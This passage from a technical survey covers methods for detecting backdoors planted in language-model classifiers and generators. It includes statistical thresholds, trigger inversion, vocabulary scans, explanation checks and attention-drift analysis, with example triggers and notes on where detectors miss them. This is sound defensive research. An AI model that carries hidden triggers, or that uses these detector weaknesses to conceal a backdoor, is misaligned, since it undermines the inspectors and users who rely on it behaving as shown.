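Even without any strong bias, a long list of names will produce some outliers. If a clean model's outlier scores follow a normal distribution, each name has a 1.25% chance of exceeding the threshold of 2.24. For 40 independent names, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − 0.0125)^40 = 0.40

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of any false flag by the number of tests. For an overall risk of 5% with 40 names, the limit for each name is 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125, which corresponds to a threshold of 3.02. Longer lists need higher thresholds. The second row below covers 40 names on a two-label classifier, where the inspector checks for shifts in both directions. The third uses the 1,319 politicians on Elbouanani and colleagues' list.

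| Number of tests | Expected false flags at 2.24 | Chance of at least one | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 40% | 3.02 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 64% | 3.23 |
| 1,319 | 17 | almost 100% | 3.96 |

The higher thresholds cost little when a backdoor is strong, like the one that scored about 58 in the earlier example.

Real scores will not fit these assumptions exactly. Names with unusually large effects, such as Afghanistan in the DistilBERT example, are probably more common than a normal distribution implies, which means more false flags. Running the probe again on new sentences removes flags caused by an unlucky choice of sentences, but not those caused by a real bias, which will show up again just as a backdoor would.

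The value of a flag also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that 1% of models have one, and that a detector catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of its flags that are right is

90 / (90 + 495) = 15%

The 1% rate of backdoored models is an assumption, since nobody knows the real figure. In a collection like TrojAI's, where about half the models have backdoors, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. If 1% of models had backdoors, a probe that detected 90% of them but applied the uncorrected threshold to 40 names would flag about 40% of clean models, and only 2% of its flags would be correct.

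If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the model, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, the 15% would rise to 77%. But two tests that both respond to a bias about the same name make related mistakes, so the inspector needs a follow-up test that gives different results for a biased classifier and a backdoored one.

### Comparing models, related names and contexts

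The most direct test is to compare the suspect model with clean reference models, as with the whole-topic texts above. If the reference models also score reviews lower when they mention Afghanistan, the suspect model probably learned the association from ordinary language. The comparison works best with models of a similar size and in the same language, since Elbouanani and colleagues found that bias varied with both. It can fail if the reference models were trained on the same poisoned public data. A difference between the models can also come from something other than a backdoor, such as training on a different collection of reviews.

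Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, object that anyone who has a clean model for the task could use it instead. This is a good argument when the clean model does the job equally well, but an inspector can still learn from older or less accurate classifiers that nobody would deploy.

A second test compares related names. A bias learned from ordinary text is likely to extend to people whom writers discuss in similar ways. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models treated Joe Biden much like Kamala Harris, and the Spanish socialist Pedro Sánchez much like the German social democrat Olaf Scholz. If one politician's name makes a classifier's output more negative but the names of close allies do not, ordinary bias is a less likely explanation. Investigators can make the same comparison using other references to the same person, such as a nickname or job title.

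However, a backdoor's effect can also spread to related words. The summarisation model with "Twitter" as its trigger also reacted to "Facebook", and a backdoor triggered by a whole topic is meant to respond to many words. So an effect confined to one exact name is evidence for a backdoor, but an effect that spreads could come from either a backdoor or ordinary bias.

The inspector should also check how an effect varies across contexts. Most published backdoors change the label of nearly every text in which the trigger can act, whereas the effect of a bias depends on the rest of the sentence. An average can hide this difference. Suppose two names each shift the probability of "positive" by 0.09 on average. One shifts it by about that amount in every review, while the other completely reverses the prediction for 9 reviews out of 100 and doesn't affect the rest. If those 9 reviews are lukewarm,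 bias is a good explanation. If they are strongly worded and all have the name in the first sentence, the inspector should suspect a backdoor that depends on the name's position.

Changing the name in a sentence should sometimes change its sentiment score. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should receive very different scores. Neither they nor Elbouanani and colleagues included backdoored models, so their results describe ordinary bias but don't measure how well any of these comparisons would identify a planted trigger.

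### Discounting words that naturally fit a label

"Magnificent" pushes any sentiment classifier toward "positive", and an inspector should not treat it as a trigger. One way to measure such natural associations is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [P(word and label) / (P(word) × P(label))]

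In the Wikipedia comments, "gay" was six times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, so its PMI with "toxic" was log₂ 6, or 2.58. "Atheist" was slightly less common in toxic comments, and its PMI was −0.15.

*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) tested a toxicity model that did not seem sensitive to the identity terms from the 2017 work. PMI better indicated which words affected the model's output. An inspector without the training data could estimate PMI from public labelled texts of the same kind. If a name strongly affects the suspect model but has a PMI near zero, the effect has no obvious natural explanation. The 2022 paper studied ordinary sensitivity and did not test whether PMI helps detect backdoors.

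Li and colleagues address the distinction more directly with a method they call implicit blacklisting. An explicit blacklist removes words such as "magnificent" from the search for triggers, but a good list may not exist for every subject. Implicit blacklisting instead penalises any candidate whose activations resemble those of real texts from the target class. Each candidate z gets a score, and lower scores are more suspicious:

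L(z) = M(z) + λK(z)

To compute M(z), the inspector adds z to texts from the other classes and averages the probability of the correct label minus the probability of the target label. M(z) ranges from 1, when the model always gives the correct label a probability of 1, to −1, when it always gives the target label a probability of 1. K(z) is the average cosine similarity between the activations for z alone and those for clean texts of the target class. "Magnificent" might have a very low M(z), but its high K(z) would move it down the ranking.

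Li and colleagues set λ, the weight of the penalty, to 40, so a difference of 0.05 in average similarity changes the score by 2, the entire range of M(z). They report that the pieces of the trigger stayed in the top 20 across a wide range of λ values.

Li and colleagues tested the method on ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small language model, that they had trained to classify film reviews. Five copies were clean, and five had a backdoor that labelled reviews containing "Tell me seriously." as positive. The inspector had 50 clean texts per class. Before searching for "positive" triggers, they still used a blacklist to exclude 3,088 words and word pieces.

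"Seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens for all five backdoored models, and the search recovered the whole phrase for some of them. The penalty did not exclude every word with an obvious positive meaning, since the top five also included "relief" and "thankfully". To detect backdoors, Li and colleagues tested both labels as possible targets in each of the ten models, which gave 20 cases. The five real backdoors were separated from the other 15 cases by two measures, the share of texts that the best candidates caused the model to misclassify and the model's confidence in those errors. They did not set a threshold in advance, and results from ten small models with one trigger phrase are weak evidence about error rates elsewhere.

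The trigger phrase also made the task easier because it has no natural link to positive reviews, whereas a contested name is often linked to one of the labels. If an attacker made a widely disliked politician's name trigger the label "negative", the name's activations might already resemble those of negative texts, and the penalty could hide the backdoor. An inspector testing names should therefore look at M(z) and K(z) separately as well as at the combined score.

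### Checking the classifier's explanation

Some classifiers built on large language models can explain their labels. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, use this ability to screen individual texts. They ask the classifier for a label and a one-sentence summary of its answer, then measure how much of the summary comes from the input:

drift = 1 − the larger of (word overlap, clause similarity)

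Word overlap is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input. Clause similarity compares the summary with each clause of the input and gives rarer words more weight. A high drift means the summary has little to do with the text. If three of a summary's four content words occur in the review, the drift is at most 0.25. The threshold is based on 256 clean texts and is meant to reject at most 5% of clean inputs.

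Liu and Zou tested two language models on five classification tasks with four kinds of backdoor, making 40 combinations. Without the check, the backdoors worked on at least 98.7% of triggered texts. With it, fewer than 2% of triggered texts both passed and received the target label in 37 of the combinations. In the worst case, a news-topic classifier, 50.3% did. The check never rejected more than 3.7% of clean texts.

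An attacker can weaken the check by also training the model to write convincing explanations. Liu and Zou tried this on the news task and allowed the check to reject 10% of clean texts. Between 69.3% and 92.4% of triggered texts then passed the check with the target label. A version that uses more computation, by requesting quotations and reclassifying parts of the text, reduced this to between 46.2% and 63.3%.

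The study does not show that the check can separate backdoors from bias, because every classifier in it had a backdoor. A clean but biased classifier that labels "I am a gay man" toxic might cite the word "gay", which would give a low drift, or it might cite an insult that is not in the sentence, which would give a high one. Testing this would require running the check on clean classifiers that are biased. The study's triggers were also rare tokens and fixed phrases, not contested names. The check does not apply to an ordinary BERT classifier, which cannot write a summary.

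### The DeepSeek-R1 case

CrowdStrike's November 2025 tests of DeepSeek-R1, which generates code rather than classifying text, show why a topic effect does not establish intent. For prompts about an industrial control system in Tibet, 68 of 250 programs were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the usual rate.

The increase fits several explanations. Someone could have trained the model to write worse code for certain groups or regions. The increase could also be a side effect of training the model to avoid subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. The training data might contain poorer code near those words, or the extra detail in the prompt might distract the model from security.

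More tests could rule out some of these explanations. If prompts about an equally remote but uncontroversial region produced the same increase, politics would be an unlikely cause. If other models also wrote worse code for Tibet, the effect would probably not be specific to DeepSeek's training. An effect that appeared only in DeepSeek's model and only for politically sensitive places would point to something in that training, but would not show that anyone wanted the code to be insecure. Elbouanani and colleagues similarly warn that their own results do not imply intentional bias. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as poisoned examples in the training data or records of the developers' decisions.

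## Searching for triggers without a topic list

An attacker may choose a trigger that an inspector would not think to list. The inspector can then try every token in the model's vocabulary, or use the network's gradients to compute a string that forces the target label. Both approaches need much more computation than a topic probe, and they also find strings that force the label even though nobody planted them.

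### Scanning the whole vocabulary

A vocabulary scan is a probe that uses every token in the model's vocabulary as a candidate trigger. BERT has 30,522 tokens, so trying each one on 20 carriers takes 610,440 runs, which is close to the size of Elbouanani and colleagues' test of politicians in one language. The inspector needs the vocabulary and the model's outputs, but doesn't need a theory about who the attacker is.

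The number of runs needed rises steeply with trigger length. BERT's vocabulary allows 932 million two-token sequences, and testing them all on the same carriers would take 18.6 billion runs. Many names are two tokens or longer, so a scan of single tokens will find such a trigger only if one of its tokens is enough to set off the backdoor.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. *TokenScanner* (2026) scans the full vocabulary of image-generating models and finds that most fragments of a trigger also produce the backdoor behaviour, as do most tokens that the model represents similarly. But this doesn't hold for some long triggers. *PICCOLO* describes a TrojAI sentiment model with the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", where no single word or pair of words from the phrase has a high attack success rate.

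A longer list also produces more false flags. Under the same assumptions as for a list of names, about 380 of BERT's tokens would exceed the 2.24 threshold by chance, and the Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to about 4.65. The correction would not prevent false flags on words like "magnificent" that naturally fit a label.

### A scan of six language models

In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues published a scan of text-generating models rather than classifiers. They planted backdoors in six models: Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 billion), OLMo 3 (7 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Some backdoors made the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, and others changed the sentiment of its answers. The trigger was either "pls" or "biden", added to the end of the prompt.

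The researchers tested a curated dictionary of possible triggers and 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary. For the refusal backdoors, they added each candidate to harmful requests from collections not used for poisoning, then ranked the candidates by attack success rate. In Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, both planted triggers worked more than 90% of the time. "Pls" also had a success rate close to the maximum in OLMo 3 and Llama 3.2.

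However, many tokens that nobody had planted also got past the models' refusals, because the poisoned training had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In Qwen3, the planted trigger ranked near the middle, so an inspector working down from the top would have checked many false leads first.

The dictionary also made the test easier than a real search. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 12,000 random ones would include a given token about 9% of the time. An inspector without a good dictionary would have to scan the rest of the vocabulary.

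Hughes and colleagues also tried greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to search for a string that produces the unwanted behaviour. It found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. They then changed the search to reward strings that also rotated the model's "refusal direction", a pattern of activations that accompanies refusals. The new strings worked better as jailbreaks, but the recovery rate was still 0%.

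A score based on curvature, computed from the second derivatives of the model's output, did help. It measures how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. The idea is that an ordinary jailbreak only weakens the refusal, whereas a planted trigger disconnects it from those weights. Scanning the vocabulary with this score, combined with a measure of refusal, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

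The gap between 42% and 0% partly reflects what each method searches for. GCG stops at any string that works, and when many strings work, nothing in the search favors the attacker's. Classifiers pose the same problem because words that naturally fit a label can also work. Still, the better method missed the trigger more than half the time, on backdoors that the researchers call simple.

It was easier to see that something was wrong with the models. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was between 7.5 percentage points lower and 10 points higher than that of models fine-tuned on clean data. A buyer would not notice this without a clean version for comparison. The strength of the refusal direction barely differed between clean and backdoored models. *ToxScreen* (2026), which appears to be the full paper on these experiments, concludes that such directions cannot be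 used to recover a backdoor, and leaves open how to find triggers that cannot be described in a few tokens.

An inspector's carrier texts may not need to resemble the poisoned ones. When the researchers trained a model to classify code as "safe" whenever a trigger word appeared, the word also made the model classify other material as safe.

### Does the inspector need to know the attacker's objective?

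Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. They give two reasons. First, language models contain countless harmless behaviours that look like backdoors. For example, writing "Respond Spanish:" before a question makes the model answer in Spanish. Second, a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for cannot find it.

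The claim is much weaker for a text classifier, because the attacker's target must be one of its labels. Even a news classifier with eight topics has only eight possible targets, so the inspector can try them all, as Li and colleagues did with their film-review models.

The argument that a backdoor leaves no trace is also doubtful for models that generate text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that uses the early layers of a fine-tuned model to score all 49,152 tokens in its vocabulary. It does not require knowing the trigger, the trigger's length or whether there is a backdoor. In a worked example, the trigger is "Quartz ledger:" and the top-ranked token is "ledger". The method returns a top-ranked token for any model, so the inspector still has to decide whether that token is a trigger.

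Harmless lookalikes occur even in classifiers. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) searches models that process program code for triggers that no attacker planted. After each find, it excludes those triggers' tokens and searches elsewhere, and it keeps finding more. An inspector who knows the target label knows what to search for, but can't tell from the label whether an attacker planted the triggers found.

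### Why gradients cannot search over words directly

Trigger inversion avoids trying every string by using gradients, which show how a small change in each number would affect the model's output. For each label y, the search looks for the string t that minimises

loss(t, y) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(y | x with t inserted)

The sum runs over n clean texts x from the other classes. The loss is 0.05 if the string gives label y a probability of 0.95 in every text, and 3.0 if that probability is 0.05. The inspector runs the search once for each label and flags the model if the lowest loss is below a threshold. This relies on backdoored models having a string that works much better than any string the search can find in a clean model.

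Gradient descent makes many small changes, but a token can't be changed by a small amount. The network uses each token's number to look up a vector in a table. There is no token halfway between number 2,126 and number 2,127, so the gradient can be computed for the vector but not for the token number.

The inspector could skip the table and adjust the vector directly, but the result usually doesn't match any word. Liu and colleagues tried this on a TrojAI model with the trigger "immensity". The search found a vector that changed the labels of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", changed only 25% of them.

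### Blending words and lowering the temperature

A better solution is to let the search blend words and then gradually force it to choose one. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, give each position in the trigger a list of adjustable numbers, w, with one number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into shares that add up to 1:

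αⱼ = exp(wⱼ / λ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ / λ)

The network then receives a blended vector, v = Σ αⱼeⱼ, where eⱼ is the vector for token j. Because v changes smoothly with w, gradients can pass back to w. If one share reaches 1 and the rest fall to 0, v is the vector of a real token.

The number λ is called the temperature. A high temperature evens out the shares, and a low one exaggerates the differences between them.

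In a small example, the vocabulary has three words, "tale", "plot" and "actor", and the trigger is one word long. Each word's number starts at 0 and the temperature is 1, so each word has a share of 1/3 at the start of the first iteration.

1. Insert the blended vector into the clean texts, run the classifier and calculate the loss.
2. Calculate how the loss would change with a larger share of each word. Suppose these slopes are −3 for "tale" and 0 for the others, so only "tale" helps. Their average, weighted by the shares, is −1.
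3. Calculate the gradient for each word, which is (share / λ) × (its slope − the average slope). This gives −0.67 for "tale" and 0.33 for each of the others.
4. Move each number against its gradient. With a step size of 0.5, "tale" rises to 0.33 and the others fall to −0.17. The share of "tale" is now 45%.

If the loss is low enough after a set number of these steps, the search halves the temperature. In the example, halving it from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of "tale" from 45% to 58% without changing w. Repeated halving pushes the blend toward a single word.

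A search that started at a low temperature would be quicker but would tend to get stuck on an ordinary word that has little effect. Staying at a high temperature is no better, because some blend of thousands of words will make almost any classifier give the wrong label, whether or not it has a backdoor. Shen and colleagues assume that the real trigger has a low loss at every temperature, so narrowing the search should not exclude it.

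By the same property, if the loss stays high after the temperature falls, the current blend is probably not near the trigger. In that case, the algorithm multiplies the temperature by 5, up to a maximum of 2, adds random noise to w and continues. The full search uses ten trigger positions and 200 passes over the clean texts, and keeps the best string of real tokens it finds.

Lowering the temperature and having the option to raise it again both improve accuracy. In a test on 40 models for each of three tasks, the full method correctly classified between 92.5% and 97.5% of the models as clean or backdoored. Without the falling temperature, accuracy was at most 62.5%, mostly because the search flagged clean models as backdoored. Without the option to raise the temperature again, accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% because the search missed more backdoors.

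On the 480 test models of TrojAI's second sentiment round, the method was 95.4% accurate and took about 200 seconds per model on one graphics card. The sentiment tests also used a clean reference model to keep the search away from words like "magnificent", but many inspectors don't have such a model.

### Other ways to construct a trigger

*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network to generate candidate triggers. This generator receives nonsense text that the suspect classifier assigns to one class, and learns to change the label the classifier assigns while altering the text as little as possible. The words it adds are the candidates. T-Miner keeps those that change the label of most texts, then checks whether any produce unusual activations inside the classifier. The second check is necessary because clean classifiers also have strings that change most labels.

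T-Miner needs no clean examples because it generates synthetic text. Azizi and colleagues tested it on 1,100 models across five tasks, including hate speech and fake news, and classified 98.75% of the models correctly. It did far worse when Shen and colleagues later tested it on the second TrojAI sentiment round, where its accuracy was 50% on the training models and 52% on the test models, no better than guessing. Each model took about 50 minutes. These models were larger transformers, and their triggers included phrases that a generator is less likely to produce.

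GRABBD, from *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers* (2022), works with real words throughout. It starts with a random trigger and uses the gradient g at the trigger word's vector to estimate what each possible replacement would do:

estimated change in loss = (vector of new word − vector of old word) · g

GRABBD ranks the whole vocabulary with one calculation. This ranking is a rough estimate, so GRABBD tests the best candidates on clean texts, then removes them from the vocabulary and starts again. It builds triggers of only one or two words, because a longer string can change the label simply by adding several negative words to a short review.

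For each label, GRABBD collects the ten most successful triggers. A label that is much easier to force than the others suggests a backdoor. The test covered 53 backdoored and 11 clean models, with 50 clean texts per label. Recall was 0.981 and precision 0.946, so the method missed one backdoor and wrongly flagged three clean models. That is a false positive rate of 27%, but precision was still high because so few of the models were clean.

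The clean models wrongly flagged as backdoored were classifiers of offensive tweets. Adding two offensive words made these models label almost any text offensive, while no string worked nearly as well at making them label text inoffensive. A clean classifier should behave this way, and anyone who read the list of triggers would immediately recognize that.

GRABBD's results for names are more encouraging. It tested the trigger "james bond" on several tasks, and each time the top three reconstructed triggers contained at least one of the two words. In a news classifier, it found that "jonathan bonds" worked on 91% of texts, although that name was not in the training data. In another case, "ian fleming", the author of the Bond novels, worked on 72%. As with "Twitter" and "Facebook", the effect had spread to related names, which makes it harder to tell which name the attacker chose.

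PICCOLO searches for whole words rather than tokens. In one model, the trigger was "immensity", which consists of three tokens, "im", "men" and "sity". A token-level search treats each position separately, and it ended up with "im", "van" and "duty", which worked on 70% of texts. PICCOLO blends entries from a dictionary of about 7,000 common words and converts each word to its tokens afterwards, so the three tokens gain or lose weight together, and its search found "immensity".

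For long phrases, PICCOLO does not try to rebuild the whole trigger. It takes the 20 to 40 most likely words and flags the model if any word or pair of words has an attack success rate above 90%. If none does, it checks whether the classifier relies unusually heavily on the presence of one of these words:

d = θ · I

θ holds the weights of a simple linear classifier, which the inspector trains to tell from the front marker's final vector whether a text contains the word. The weights show which numbers in that vector record the word's presence. I holds each number's importance for the target label, which the inspector measures by varying the numbers one at a time. A large d means that the text classifier bases its decision on the same numbers that record the word. The seven-word trigger that began with "discern" gave a d of 193, while a clean model gave at most 119 in the same comparison.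 Liu and colleagues set the threshold at 170 by experiment.

PICCOLO flagged 213 of the 240 backdoored test models in the second sentiment round and 18 of the 240 clean ones. If 1% of models had backdoors, as in the earlier example, about 11% of its flags would be correct.

PICCOLO also reached at least 90% accuracy on the *Hidden Killer* attack for all six combinations of dataset and model, even though the trigger there is a sentence structure. The rewritten texts often begin with phrases such as "when you", and the classifier had learned to react to those words. A search over words can therefore expose structural triggers that tend to come with particular words.

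Contested names are harder to find with this dictionary because few of them are common words. Liu and colleagues tested triggers from outside the original 7,000 words. When the triggers came from a list of 14,000 words, PICCOLO detected 58% of the models with its original dictionary and 83% with that list as its dictionary. Memory limited the researchers to 21,000 words. An inspector can also add names to the dictionary, but choosing them brings back some of the guesswork that inversion was supposed to remove.

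SemInv, the newest of these methods, favours triggers that read naturally. *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the loss when a language model assigns low probability to the trigger or the text containing it. In one TrojAI model, the string with the lowest ordinary loss was "marven", but the penalty led the search to the real trigger, "tale". The method should also suit names and topics, since they read naturally, although the study did not test any contested ones.

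SemInv then tries each candidate at the start, middle and end of texts, on different classes, and with some of its tokens removed. Many planted triggers work only under certain conditions, so SemInv treats a large difference in success between conditions as evidence of a backdoor. This test helps most with backdoored models whose loss is too high for a simple threshold to detect.

The table compares the methods. The first two accuracy figures are for each paper's own models, and the last three are for the test models of TrojAI's second sentiment round.

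| Source | Method | Models tested | Accuracy | Needed besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi and colleagues | T-Miner | 1,100 | 98.75% | nothing |
| *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers* | GRABBD | 64 | 94% | 50 clean texts per label |
| Liu and colleagues | PICCOLO | 3,839 | 90.7% | up to 20 clean texts per label |
| Shen and colleagues | falling temperature | about 1,700 | 95.4% | 20 clean texts per label and a clean model |
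| Xie and colleagues | SemInv | three TrojAI rounds and smaller sets | 94.2% | 20 clean texts and a language model |

Xie and colleagues report that SemInv beat every older method they ran, including the falling-temperature method. But their figure for SemInv is slightly below the 95.4% that the inventors of the falling-temperature method measured for their own. With differences this small, the choice of settings may matter as much as the choice of method. All five methods require access to the model's internals. None reliably rebuilds the exact trigger, so they are better at showing that a backdoor probably exists than at identifying the name or phrase that activates it.

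### Trigger inversion in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew larger. It gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. The team led by Purdue University, which developed PICCOLO and the falling-temperature method, had the most consistent scores on text. The table gives the ROC-AUC for its entries and those of a team from Indiana University.

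| Text round | Purdue | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Recognising names of people and places, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The March 2021 scores may overstate how well the detectors work. Liu and colleagues note that many triggers in that round's test models also appeared in the published training models, so a detector could learn the triggers themselves. Purdue's own entry for the round included a trained classifier. Later rounds did not have this overlap.

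According to Reese and colleagues, inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. It can fail when several triggers lead to the same label, or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. A backdoor that reacts to a whole topic meets both conditions, since many different, ordinary words can set it off. Reese and colleagues suggest that methods that use a network's internal representations may handle such triggers better but transfer less well between model designs.

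Models that generate text pose a further problem, because the inspector does not have a short list of possible outputs to test. The inspector can let the model write freely, in the hope that it reproduces its poisoned training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 such texts from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor.

BAIT, developed at Purdue, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes the model write a fixed sentence. Training on that sentence teaches the model to continue it, so once the first token is in place, the next ones become very likely even without the trigger. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of ordinary prompts and averages the model's next-token predictions. It follows the most likely continuations and flags the model if one stays highly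 probable whatever the prompt.

In tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older search methods. Three of the models were closed OpenAI models that the researchers had fine-tuned through the company's interface, so BAIT does not need the weights. It also had a perfect score in TrojAI's language-model round. BAIT is a direct counterexample to the claim of Hughes and colleagues, because the inspector does not have to know the attacker's objective.

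The counterexample covers only backdoors with a fixed output. A model backdoored to answer harmful requests, or to write more negatively about a politician, produces different words each time, so BAIT has no fixed sentence to look for. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem because they have too many possible inputs and their triggers are too subtle for traditional detection. A classifier built on such a model is easier to inspect because its labels are the only outputs to test.

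## Detecting backdoors from attention patterns

Trigger inversion often finds several strings that force the target label, and the label alone does not show which of them an attacker planted. An inspector who has the weights can also look at how the model processes each string. In a backdoored BERT classifier, many attention heads shift their focus to the trigger, which seldom happens in clean models. Models that generate text can show a different pattern, which Microsoft used in a scanner published in February 2026.

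### A small example of attention drift

The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Lyu and colleagues found in backdoored BERT models. The text is "brilliant over acting", followed by BERT's end marker. Each row shows how one token divides its attention among all the tokens, in a single attention head.

| | brilliant | over | acting | end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
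| over | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| acting | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| end marker | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Three of the four rows have their largest weight on "brilliant", so this head mainly passes on information about that word. The attacker's trigger is "entirely". When someone adds it to the front of the text, the weights become:

| | entirely | brilliant | over | acting | end marker |
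|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entirely | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| brilliant | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| over | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| acting | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| end marker | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Four of the five rows now have their largest weight on "entirely". The weight that "over" places on "brilliant" has fallen from 0.70 to 0.06. In a clean model, a neutral word like "entirely" would usually leave most of the attention where it was.

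### Attention focus heads

Lyu and colleagues call a head an attention focus head if a large enough share of the tokens in a text place their largest weight on the same token, t:

(number of tokens whose largest weight is on t) ÷ n > α

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and α is a threshold the inspector chooses. The condition has to hold in more than β texts from a small test set, and t can be a different word in each text. In the example, the share is 3/4 without the trigger and 4/5 with it, so with α = 0.6 the head meets the condition both times, but with a different t.

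The type of head depends on its focus token in clean text:

- A semantic head focuses on a strongly positive or negative word, such as "brilliant".
- A separator head focuses on the front or end marker, a comma or a full stop.
- A non-semantic head focuses on any other token, such as "acting".

A head drifts if its focus moves from one of these tokens to the trigger. The example shows a semantic head drifting.

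### How often heads drift in BERT sentiment models

Lyu and colleagues inserted the real triggers into reviews and, for each type of head, counted the models in which at least one head drifted. The table gives this count as a percentage of backdoored models, then of clean ones.

| Reviews | Semantic heads | Separator heads | Non-semantic heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 79 / 10 | 86 / 1 | 81 / 18 |
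| SST-2 | 74 / 16 | 80 / 1 | 81 / 28 |
| Yelp | 82 / 5 | 93 / 1 | 89 / 12 |
| Amazon | 81 / 8 | 89 / 0 | 91 / 28 |

Separator heads distinguish the two groups best, partly because their threshold was stricter. They had to meet the condition in more than 36 texts, whereas the other types needed only 5. Detection would also be harder in practice than these figures suggest, because the researchers knew the triggers and an inspector would not.

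Each model had 96 heads, 8 in each of its 12 layers. On clean IMDB reviews, the average backdoored model had about 7 semantic, 47 separator and 10 non-semantic focus heads. The trigger caused about 70% of the semantic and non-semantic heads to drift, but only 29% of the separator heads. Most of the drifting heads were in the last three layers.

The same group later simplified the test in *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022). They looked only at texts containing the trigger and asked whether the trigger was a head's focus token, without checking where the head had focused before the trigger was added. They found at least one such head in 75% to 92% of backdoored BERT models and in 3% to 10% of clean ones. The accuracy and attack success rates match those of the earlier models exactly, so this is probably a second analysis of the same models rather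 than an independent replication.

The pattern can also be common in clean models. When the group ran the simplified test on image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, 64% of the clean models had at least one such head. An inspector would therefore need clean reference models to know what is normal for an unfamiliar kind of model.

### Does the drift cause the wrong label?

An attention head can focus on the trigger without affecting the label, since later parts of the network may not use its output. Lyu and colleagues made three further measurements, some of which give stronger evidence of causation than others.

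Entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the weights p in one row of the attention table. In the example, the entropy of the row for "over" falls from 1.32 bits to 0.90 bits when the trigger appears. The average entropy of drifting heads also fell on all four collections of reviews and for all three head types. This confirms that the trigger concentrates attention, but it does not show that the concentration changes the label.

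Attribution comes closer, because it includes the effect on the model's output:

Attr(A) = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(sA)/∂A ds

Here A is the head's attention table, F is the model's output, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The calculation scales the attention up from zero (s = 0) to its actual level (s = 1) and adds up how sensitive the output is to each entry along the way. A large attention weight gets an attribution near zero if it has little effect on the output.

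In the drifting separator heads of the backdoored IMDB models, tokens placed an average attention weight of 0.67 on the trigger, with an average attribution of 0.14. Both figures were 0.00 in clean models. So the backdoored models' output responds to attention on the trigger. But attribution uses gradients and doesn't alter the model, so it cannot show what would happen without these heads.

To test this directly, Lyu and colleagues pruned the drifting heads, blocking all information passing through them, and counted how many triggered reviews the model then labelled correctly.

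| Reviews | Without semantic heads | Without separator heads | Without non-semantic heads | Without all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | +2.17 | +22.29 | +6.04 | +30.81 |
| SST-2 | +0.10 | +15.00 | +1.82 | +23.15 |
| Yelp | +2.13 | +21.60 | +6.95 | +32.02 |
| Amazon | +2.78 | +16.53 | +8.06 | +21.67 |

The figures are gains in percentage points. Lyu and colleagues had expected semantic heads to matter most in a sentiment task, and suggest that separator heads had the largest effect because there are more of them. On IMDB, the attack originally succeeded on 96.82% of triggered reviews, so after the gain of about 31 points, roughly two-thirds still received the attacker's label. The backdoor can therefore work without the drifting heads, though they contribute to it.

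Even the gain of 31 points may overstate their role. *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* reports that switching off the heads focused on the trigger reduced attack success by 27 to 28 points in BERT, but also reduced accuracy on clean reviews by 19 to 22 points. Randomly damaging a two-label classifier pushes both attack success and clean accuracy towards 50%, so some of the fall in attack success may be unrelated to the trigger. Switching off the same number of other heads would show how much of the fall is due to general damage. The evidence is stronger in image classifiers, where attack success fell by 55 to 68 points and clean accuracy by less than 5.

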